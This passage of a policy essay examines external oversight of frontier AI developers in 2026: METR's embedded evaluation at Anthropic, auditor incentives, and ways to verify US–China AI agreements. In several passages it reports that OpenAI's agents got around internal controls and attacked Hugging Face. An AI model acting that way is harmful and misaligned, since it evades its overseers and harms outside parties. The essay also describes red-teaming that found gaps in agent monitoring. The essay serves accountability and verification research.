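A blogger who writes as SE Gyges rejects the comparison with bank supervision, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it assesses, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. An accountant with strong social ties to a client's employees might have to decline the job. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have such ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

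Gyges is right about the difference in authority. Bank supervisors work for the government, so a bank can't make them leave, and they can order it to change. METR is inside Anthropic by invitation. Gyges also suspects the arrangement is an attempt to evade real oversight, but the evidence so far doesn't support that. METR used its access to publish a finding that made Anthropic's public report look too reassuring.

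Legal power isn't enough either. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough. An embedded evaluator with the power to halt a release could also identify a problem and fail to act on it in time. Without that power, an evaluator who finds a serious danger can only tell the company and then the public, and hope one of them acts.

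### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, between Amodei's promise and METR's arrival, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's new name for AI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the accord calls for:

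1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keeps them from hacking into systems they weren't meant to enter.
2. **An internal checking team.** Its members confirm that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they find.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls work.
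4. **A committee of independent directors.** It receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This structure is sensible and familiar from banks and other large companies. The fourth layer matters most for a release decision, because directors, unlike auditors, can overrule a chief executive. But Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several signatories already had some of these practices. OpenAI already had internal controls when its agents got around them and attacked Hugging Face.

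The accord sets no deadline for any of the layers and no penalty for leaving one out. It doesn't give the external auditor a standard to apply, define independence, or require the auditor's findings to be published. A company could hire a friendly consultant for two weeks, file the report and plausibly claim to have complied. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Eleven days earlier, subscribers had sued four of them for allegedly coordinating a slowdown. Amazon, which also develops models, didn't sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

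Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility. The accord mentions that laws might eventually make sense.

Anthropic's embedded evaluators are the clearest follow-up to the accord so far, and the company's October update cites it. But the accord probably didn't prompt them, because Amodei had promised them more than two weeks before the signing. OpenAI had also promised outside evaluators employee-like access before it signed. There is much less public evidence of what Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have done about an external auditor since the signing.

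### OpenAI and three dismissed researchers

On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, the people who should have warned the executives did so, and the failure came afterwards. More internal checking wouldn't have helped unless the directors, or someone outside the company, had also heard the warnings and could act on them.

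OpenAI gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to test how it monitored its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) found gaps in that monitoring, and OpenAI has since widened it.

On 9 October, about two weeks before METR published that review, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

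The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how METR was communicated with, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the policies and the messages. A company is entitled to limit what employees share, even with an evaluator it has invited in, and an employee can break such a rule in good faith. Whoever is right, other OpenAI employees with a worrying result to explain to METR may now ask a lawyer first, or say nothing.

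Evaluators depend on conversations with employees, because documents rarely show where the problems are. Anthropic also lists speaking with employees among the advantages of embedding evaluators. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and, at the highest level, rewards for employees who reveal hidden computing or theft. An access agreement could let staff answer an evaluator's questions without risking their jobs and require the evaluator to keep the answers confidential.

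### When the audited company pays

An auditor who depends on a company's fees may go easy on it. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The law required the plants to have their pollution audited, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

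The researchers left about half the plants under this system. For the other half, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team then repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, the auditors could earn more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The plants also reduced their pollution, which suggests that they had been relying on lenient audits. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't separate the effect of the payment from that of the repeated measurements.

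A small calculation shows why both help. Suppose that an auditor earns a fee F each year and expects to keep a client for n more years. An honest bad report loses the client with probability r. A false good report costs the auditor S if somebody discovers it, which happens with probability p. Honesty pays when

p × S ≥ r × n × F.

Brundage and colleagues put the minimum fee for a level 2 audit at roughly $1 million. The other numbers in this example are invented. If an auditor expects to earn that fee every year for five more years, an honest bad report has a 50% chance (r) of ending the work, and a false report has a 20% chance (p) of coming to light, then the auditor's loss from being caught (S) has to be at least $12.5 million to outweigh the income that honesty puts at risk. Assigning auditors at random reduces r to zero, because the client can no longer choose a replacement. Repeated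 checks raise p.

Under California's law, as in the old Gujarat system, the company chooses and pays its auditor. The law bans fees that depend on the result, but this doesn't change r, because the auditor can still lose next year's contract. The agency could reduce the danger by suspending lenient auditors, which would raise S, but only if somebody checks the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. At level 3, they would also require someone other than the company to pay the auditor.

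METR avoids the fee problem because it is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies. It also refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. But it uses a large amount of free computing from the companies it studies and needs their permission for inside access. Losing that access could hurt METR more than losing a fee would, since nobody else could supply it. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that being "a purely independent evaluator is nearly impossible right now".

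In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Together, that averages at least $400 million a year, enough for 80 audits at $5 million each. The money could help relieve the shortage of evaluators. But Accenture's independence is a problem, because it earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI and shares a very large project with the company it is supposed to assess. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or report.

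The Gujarat remedy would also be harder to apply to AI. A second team can measure the same chimney again and compare the numbers. It could also repeat one of Anthropic's tests or check whether staff followed the release procedure. But it would be harder to check METR's judgement that the July models might have crossed a threshold, because the experts found the evidence ambiguous. A second team would need the same access, and might still disagree in good faith.

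## Checking compliance between states

METR has inside access to Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. The US and Chinese governments are unlikely to give each other's inspectors that kind of access to their best models. If they agreed to limit AI development, each would have to check the other's compliance without seeing what the other had built.

Most proposals start with chips, because few companies can make advanced ones and frontier training takes thousands of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) says a state would want to know where a rival's chips are, what they are doing, and what the resulting models can do. Looking for chips resembles ordinary arms control, but finding out what a secret model can do is much harder. No treaty provides for any of these checks today.

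### What a chip could record

Shavit (2023) worked out a basic method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after an early DeepMind language model. It has five steps:

1. **Register.** The countries that produce advanced chips keep track of who owns each one.
2. **Snapshot.** At random moments, software built into the chip copies whatever part of a model's weights is in its memory. The owner keeps the copy, and the chip keeps a hash of it.
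3. **Transcript.** The owner stores a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
4. **Sample.** Inspectors pick registered chips at random and examine them on site or at a neutral location. They read the hashes, check the serial numbers and look for tampering.
5. **Partial rerun.** For each hash, the owner has to produce a matching transcript. The two sides then repeat parts of the training to check that it really leads to those weights.

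The snapshots have to be taken at random times, because an owner who knew the schedule could load false weights just beforehand. Inspectors would have to limit the rerun to part of the training, since repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original run. With an accurate transcript, they could check the amount of computation used, whether the training data contained code for cyberattacks, and how the finished model scored on an agreed test.

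Sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. Suppose that a country has 100,000 registered chips and secretly uses 3,200 of them for 90 days to train a model past an agreed limit. A chip picked at random has a 3.2% chance of being one of them. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has about a 95% chance of recording at least one in a month. Each inspection therefore finds evidence about 3% of the time, and the number n needed for a 90% chance of catching the country is the solution of

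(1 − 0.03)ⁿ = 0.1, which gives n ≈ 75.

That is 25 inspections a month. If the country had ten million chips, catching the same 3,200 would take more than 7,500 inspections in those 90 days. Shavit estimated that finding runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world might take 232,000 inspections a year, assuming ten million chips about seven times as fast as the ones in this example. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 people, fewer than the IAEA's 280 inspectors in 2021, so staff would be a minor cost of such a treaty.

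The harder problems are technical. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to find them. Software inside a chip can't easily distinguish training a model from simulating the climate, so Shavit would exempt some chips until someone solves that problem. And if a country trains a forbidden model, it can copy the weights afterwards without leaving a trace on the monitored chips.

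### Which training runs a state could hide

Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. To see how large a secret run could be, suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip performs

4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

| Training run | Chips for 90 days | Power | Cost of the chips at $30,000 each |
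|---|---|---|---|
| **10²⁴ FLOP** | 320 | 0.45 megawatts | $10 million |
| **10²⁵ FLOP** | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | $100 million |
| **10²⁷ FLOP** | 320,000 | 450 megawatts | $10 billion |

A state could probably hide a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The chips would fit in one industrial building and use about as much electricity as 3,700 American homes, which is normal for a factory. If the state spread the run over a year, it would need only about 800 chips and 1.1 megawatts. The main difficulty would be getting the chips without anyone recording the sale.

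The run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be much harder to hide. It would use nearly half the output of a large nuclear reactor, and its power lines and cooling equipment would be visible in satellite images. A state could instead spread the work over 100 buildings of 4.5 megawatts each. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that such distributed training will become possible with little loss of efficiency. But the state would still have to hide 320,000 chips and the staff who run them.

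A state that wanted to break an agreement might find it easier to use a known data centre than a secret one. It could tell inspectors that 320,000 chips were answering chatbot questions when they were actually training a new model. A register and satellite images would not reveal this, so inspectors also need evidence of what the chips are doing.

### Why a FLOP count does not reveal capability

A state that knew exactly how much computation a rival had used would still be unsure what the rival's models could do, because as algorithms improve, the same FLOP limit allows more capable models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) uses a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, a hidden training run of 10²⁵ FLOP two years from now could produce a model that would take 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP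 to train today. Progress also comes in jumps, and the paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

Distillation and better tools can also make a model more capable without adding much to the FLOP count. Two training runs of the same size can produce very different models if one uses medical data and the other uses code for breaking into networks.

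In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) would ideally want international approval of a safety case for each dangerous system. They think the field understands AI safety too poorly to specify such a case, so they accept computation as a substitute. Counting FLOP is a reasonable way to find the training runs that deserve attention, but two states could both keep to a FLOP limit and still end up with models that can break into each other's power grids.

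### From registers to whistleblowers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between searching for hidden activity and checking declared activity. It describes six layers of evidence: security features in chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These are more useful when combined with a chip register and inspections.

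| Method | What it can detect | What secrets it exposes | Whether it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip register** | Missing chips, and how much computing power a country has | The size and location of data centres, possibly including military ones | Sellers have records, but there is no international register |
| **Data-centre inspection** | Undeclared chips and tampering | Equipment and layout, and perhaps code or weights | For nuclear sites, but not under any AI treaty |
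| **Partial rerun** | A false account of how a model was trained | Data, code and weights, unless both sides trust the computer that does the rerun | In research, but not secure enough for rival states |
| **Network monitoring** | Chips working together on something the owner did not declare | The traffic between chips, which could reveal the model | Some parts exist, but not a tested system |
| **Power sensors** | More computation than the owner declared | How hard a data centre is working and when | Meters exist, but nobody can match their readings to AI work reliably enough |
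| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | Anything that staff know and are willing to tell | Potentially any secret the staff know | Such programmes exist in other fields and could start fairly quickly |
| **Intelligence** | Hidden sites, large purchases and sometimes plans | Whatever spies manage to steal | Yes, though its reach is secret |

A treaty could also limit the network connecting the chips instead of only monitoring it. Thousands of chips training one model constantly exchange results, but chips answering separate users' questions need to communicate much less. If inspectors allowed only slow connections between small groups of chips, a data centre could still run existing models but would struggle to train a large new one. Shavit suggests something similar for small research clusters exempt from monitoring. Inspections would reveal very little about the models, since inspectors would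 mostly look at cables and switches. But the limit would work less well if developers learned to train over slow connections, and inspectors would need a way to tell whether someone had rewired the building between visits.

Baker and colleagues think that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. Harack and colleagues, however, consider evidence from people too unreliable for an agreement to depend on. They are probably right about a determined state, which can choose loyal staff, tell each of them very little and threaten anyone who talks.

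Weak evidence from several methods can still add up. Suppose that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each have a 30% chance of exposing a secret project. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

This would be enough to deter cheating in the earlier inspection example, which required at least a 50% chance of detection. But a state that frightens its whistleblowers also frightens the people inspectors interview. If whistleblowing and interviews fail together, the true chance of detection could be closer to 50%.

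Verification would also take time to develop. Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Monitoring devices outside the chip might take only months to develop, because they can use older, simpler technology. New functions inside chips would take years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and customers would have to replace their old ones. In April 2026, Harack was still urging governments and companies to start this work.

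### Chips that attest and chips that expire

Some chips can already use a secret key installed at the factory to sign a statement of which software they are running, and someone far away can check the signature. This is called remote attestation, and it is part of confidential computing, which also hides data from the machine's owner. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) notes that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips both support remote attestation.

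Attestation could show that a chip ran an approved program without revealing the model's weights. But China would have to trust that Nvidia had put no secret functions in the chip, and the United States would have to trust Huawei in the same way. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A government can also attack a chip in its own possession for as long as it likes.

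A chip with a renewable licence would perform a set number of calculations, or work until a set date, and then stop until it received a new signed permission. The licence would not reveal how anyone had used the chip, but a smuggled chip would eventually stop working. No leading AI chip is publicly known to need an international licence of this kind. Nvidia once used signed software to slow cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards, but users found ways around it.

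The larger difficulty is deciding who renews the licence. If China and the United States both had to agree, either could shut down the other's data centres, including those that serve hospitals and banks, by refusing. If each government renewed its own licences, the system would not restrain a government that decided to cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would prevent one government from abusing the system, but it could let a cheater's allies protect the cheater by withholding approval.

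### Testing a model without seeing it

To learn what a model can do, a state has to test it. Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard. If China wanted to test an American model, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Trusted hardware in the American data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short code tied to the exact model, during training or use.
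2. The American developer later sends the encrypted model to the neutral data centre, where a computer checks it against the code. This stops the developer from substituting a weaker model.
3. China sends its own encrypted tests.
4. The tests run inside the neutral data centre, and only the agreed result comes out. It might show, for example, that the model scored below a limit on hacking.

This keeps the model hidden from China and the tests hidden from the United States, so rivals could check a result without trusting the tester, whereas UK AISI's Zero Energy range requires that trust.

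OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated part of this with UK AISI and Anthropic. The participants inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. This shows that the method works between organisations that want it to work. Harack thinks companies and testing institutes could use it at scale now, but he warns that it might be foolhardy to assume the security would hold if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

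The tests would also be weaker than the best ones available today. Human experts improve a test by watching how the model fails and trying something else, which they can't do if they see only a final score. As with other tests, a reassuring score would be much weaker evidence than an alarming one.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at MIRI, don't think testing would make superintelligence safe enough to build. They fear it would cause human extinction, so they want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. Their draft treaty is the strictest detailed design:

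- **Training limits.** Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
- **Chips.** Governments would track down existing AI chips and register new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
- **Inspectors.** They would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant devices could later take over some of the work.
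- **Research.** Governments would ban research that makes general models more capable or makes cheating harder to detect. They would check this through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.
- **Enforcement.** The United States and China would lead a council that governs the treaty. Members could impose sanctions on a country that tried to build superintelligence and, if necessary, take stronger action to disrupt the project.

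The treaty's upper limit on training compute is a hundredth of California's threshold. It is also below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would make exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

The chip limit works much better for the upper threshold than for the lower one. At the speed in the earlier example, 16 chips would pass 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, so a small group could carry out an unapproved run without exceeding the limit. The same group would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after five years could match one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. Such improvement is the main reason for the ban on research.

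That ban is also the hardest part to defend. Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "normally a bad idea" and want to make them as narrow as possible. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which makes monitoring more feasible. But ideas are harder to monitor than chips, which inspectors can count. A researcher can have an idea at home and not tell anyone, and inspectors might notice it only when someone used it in a training run.

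The treaty would also give governments new ways to watch researchers and control computing. Scher and colleagues reply that the current course is more dangerous, because it could leave between one and ten people in charge of superintelligence. This is a strong reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doubts it would be accepting surveillance to prevent a danger that may not arise.

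Others would prefer a shorter halt, during which AI could help researchers learn how to make stronger AI safe. Scher and colleagues agree that five years might help substantially, but they don't want to rely on early systems that may be too weak to solve the problem or may not work toward a solution. They would end the halt only after years of successful safety research and with strong controls against misuse.

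The most serious objection may be that the treaty is already out of date. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it would be technically sufficient if states adopted it then. They wanted to stop before anyone trained AI that could substantially automate AI research, because once such AI existed, governments would also have to control how people used existing models. METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a treaty signed now would probably need those more invasive controls.

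Enforcement would be difficult too. Washington and Beijing together could put heavy pressure on almost any other country, but neither could safely use force against the other. If one of them left, the treaty would give the other some warning and probably little more. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for a full agreement does not yet exist, and they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

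### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun with a much smaller step, an alert system for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026 and kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed to it at the White House that week. They did not sign a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

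*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces each government's own announcement of the result. The White House described a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for related incidents, while China's State Council called them an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The difference in name probably has no practical effect, since in both versions the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits.

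Neither the US nor China has publicly explained which incidents would warrant a hotline call, who would answer it or what would happen next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The July attack on Hugging Face shows why those details would matter. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible, so the US government could not have warned anyone before then. If the agents had attacked a Chinese company instead, Beijing might have spent that week wondering whether the American government was behind the attack. A hotline could help most during that week, because American officials could at least deny ordering the attack and offer to investigate.

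The dialogue could eventually be more useful for release decisions. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sharing methods would not require either country to test a particular model or show the other its results, but states would need to understand each other's tests before they could check them.

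Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", but the governments are not publicly known to have defined them. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That promise would be very hard to verify. Harack and colleagues rate detailed rules on AI weapons as only partly verifiable even after five years of work, because the weapons move around and armies keep them secret.

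The two governments are also still in dispute over chips. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new restrictions will test the improved relationship. A register of chips would be especially hard to negotiate now, because China might reveal how it had got around American controls if it declared all its advanced chips.

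Neither the hotline nor the dialogue gives either country any power over the other's releases. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The two leaders are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What China has asked for

Chinese officials support international rules on AI but object to rules that would preserve an American advantage. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, from October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control and for testing based on a system's level of risk. It also says all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposes using "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply chain, which clearly refers to export controls. In September 2026, Xi again said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

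Beijing could use this position to support inspections that applied equally to both countries. The position would be much harder to reconcile with a treaty that let the United States withhold chips from China while inspecting the chips China already had. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The plans emphasised cooperation and help for developing countries, and didn't include inspectors who could examine a member's data centres without its consent.

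The senior Chinese scholars Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan have gone further. In September 2024, they joined Western researchers in a statement from Venice that called for research into ways for states to verify safety claims by developers and possibly by other states. Harack and colleagues cite the statement as a sign that academics in several countries see the need for verification, though it doesn't commit the Chinese government.

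### The United Nations and the testing institutes

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that deal only with civilian AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, and the Assembly set its first two meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

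The panel could help states agree on which abilities are dangerous, much as the UN's climate panel does for the effects of warming. But it has no right to demand a model, and neither body can delay a release. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a separate paper by the UN's scientific advisers, describes a trusted verification system as potentially one of the most important ways to reduce the risks. Creating one would need the consent of the countries that build the models. In September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

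An international network of government testing institutes has more of the relevant expertise. It began work in November 2024, and its members include the United States, Britain, the European Union and Japan, but not China. The institutes compare methods and run joint tests, which makes it easier for them to trust each other's results. The network has no power over releases, and a member can act on a bad result only if its own law allows it, as EU law now does.

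These institutes can already test the best Chinese models without China's help, because the developers publish the weights. CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 this way in July. China can't do the same with GPT-6 Astra, because it can access only the version OpenAI sells, which has safeguards on. For now, open release makes Chinese capabilities easier to verify than American ones, although it doesn't reveal what Chinese developers have kept private.

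### Allies who depend on Washington

American allies are in a better position than China, but they still depend on decisions made in the United States. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get Claude Mythos for safety testing, according to the commentator tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. This gave Britain some influence, which the institute had earned through its expertise. But when Anthropic left the institute out of testing for Mythos 5.1, Britain had no legal way to object.

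The US government can also overrule a company that wants to share a model, as it did with its June export controls. A dispute between the government and one company could cut off an ally's access to a model it was testing, or to one that its hospitals were using to find flaws in their software.

The European Union has more leverage, since it can fine a developer that refuses to let it evaluate a model. But if the AI Office demanded access to a model's source code and the American government forbade the developer to export it, the developer would have to break one side's rules or leave the European market. The European and American authorities have no publicly known agreement on which order a developer should follow.
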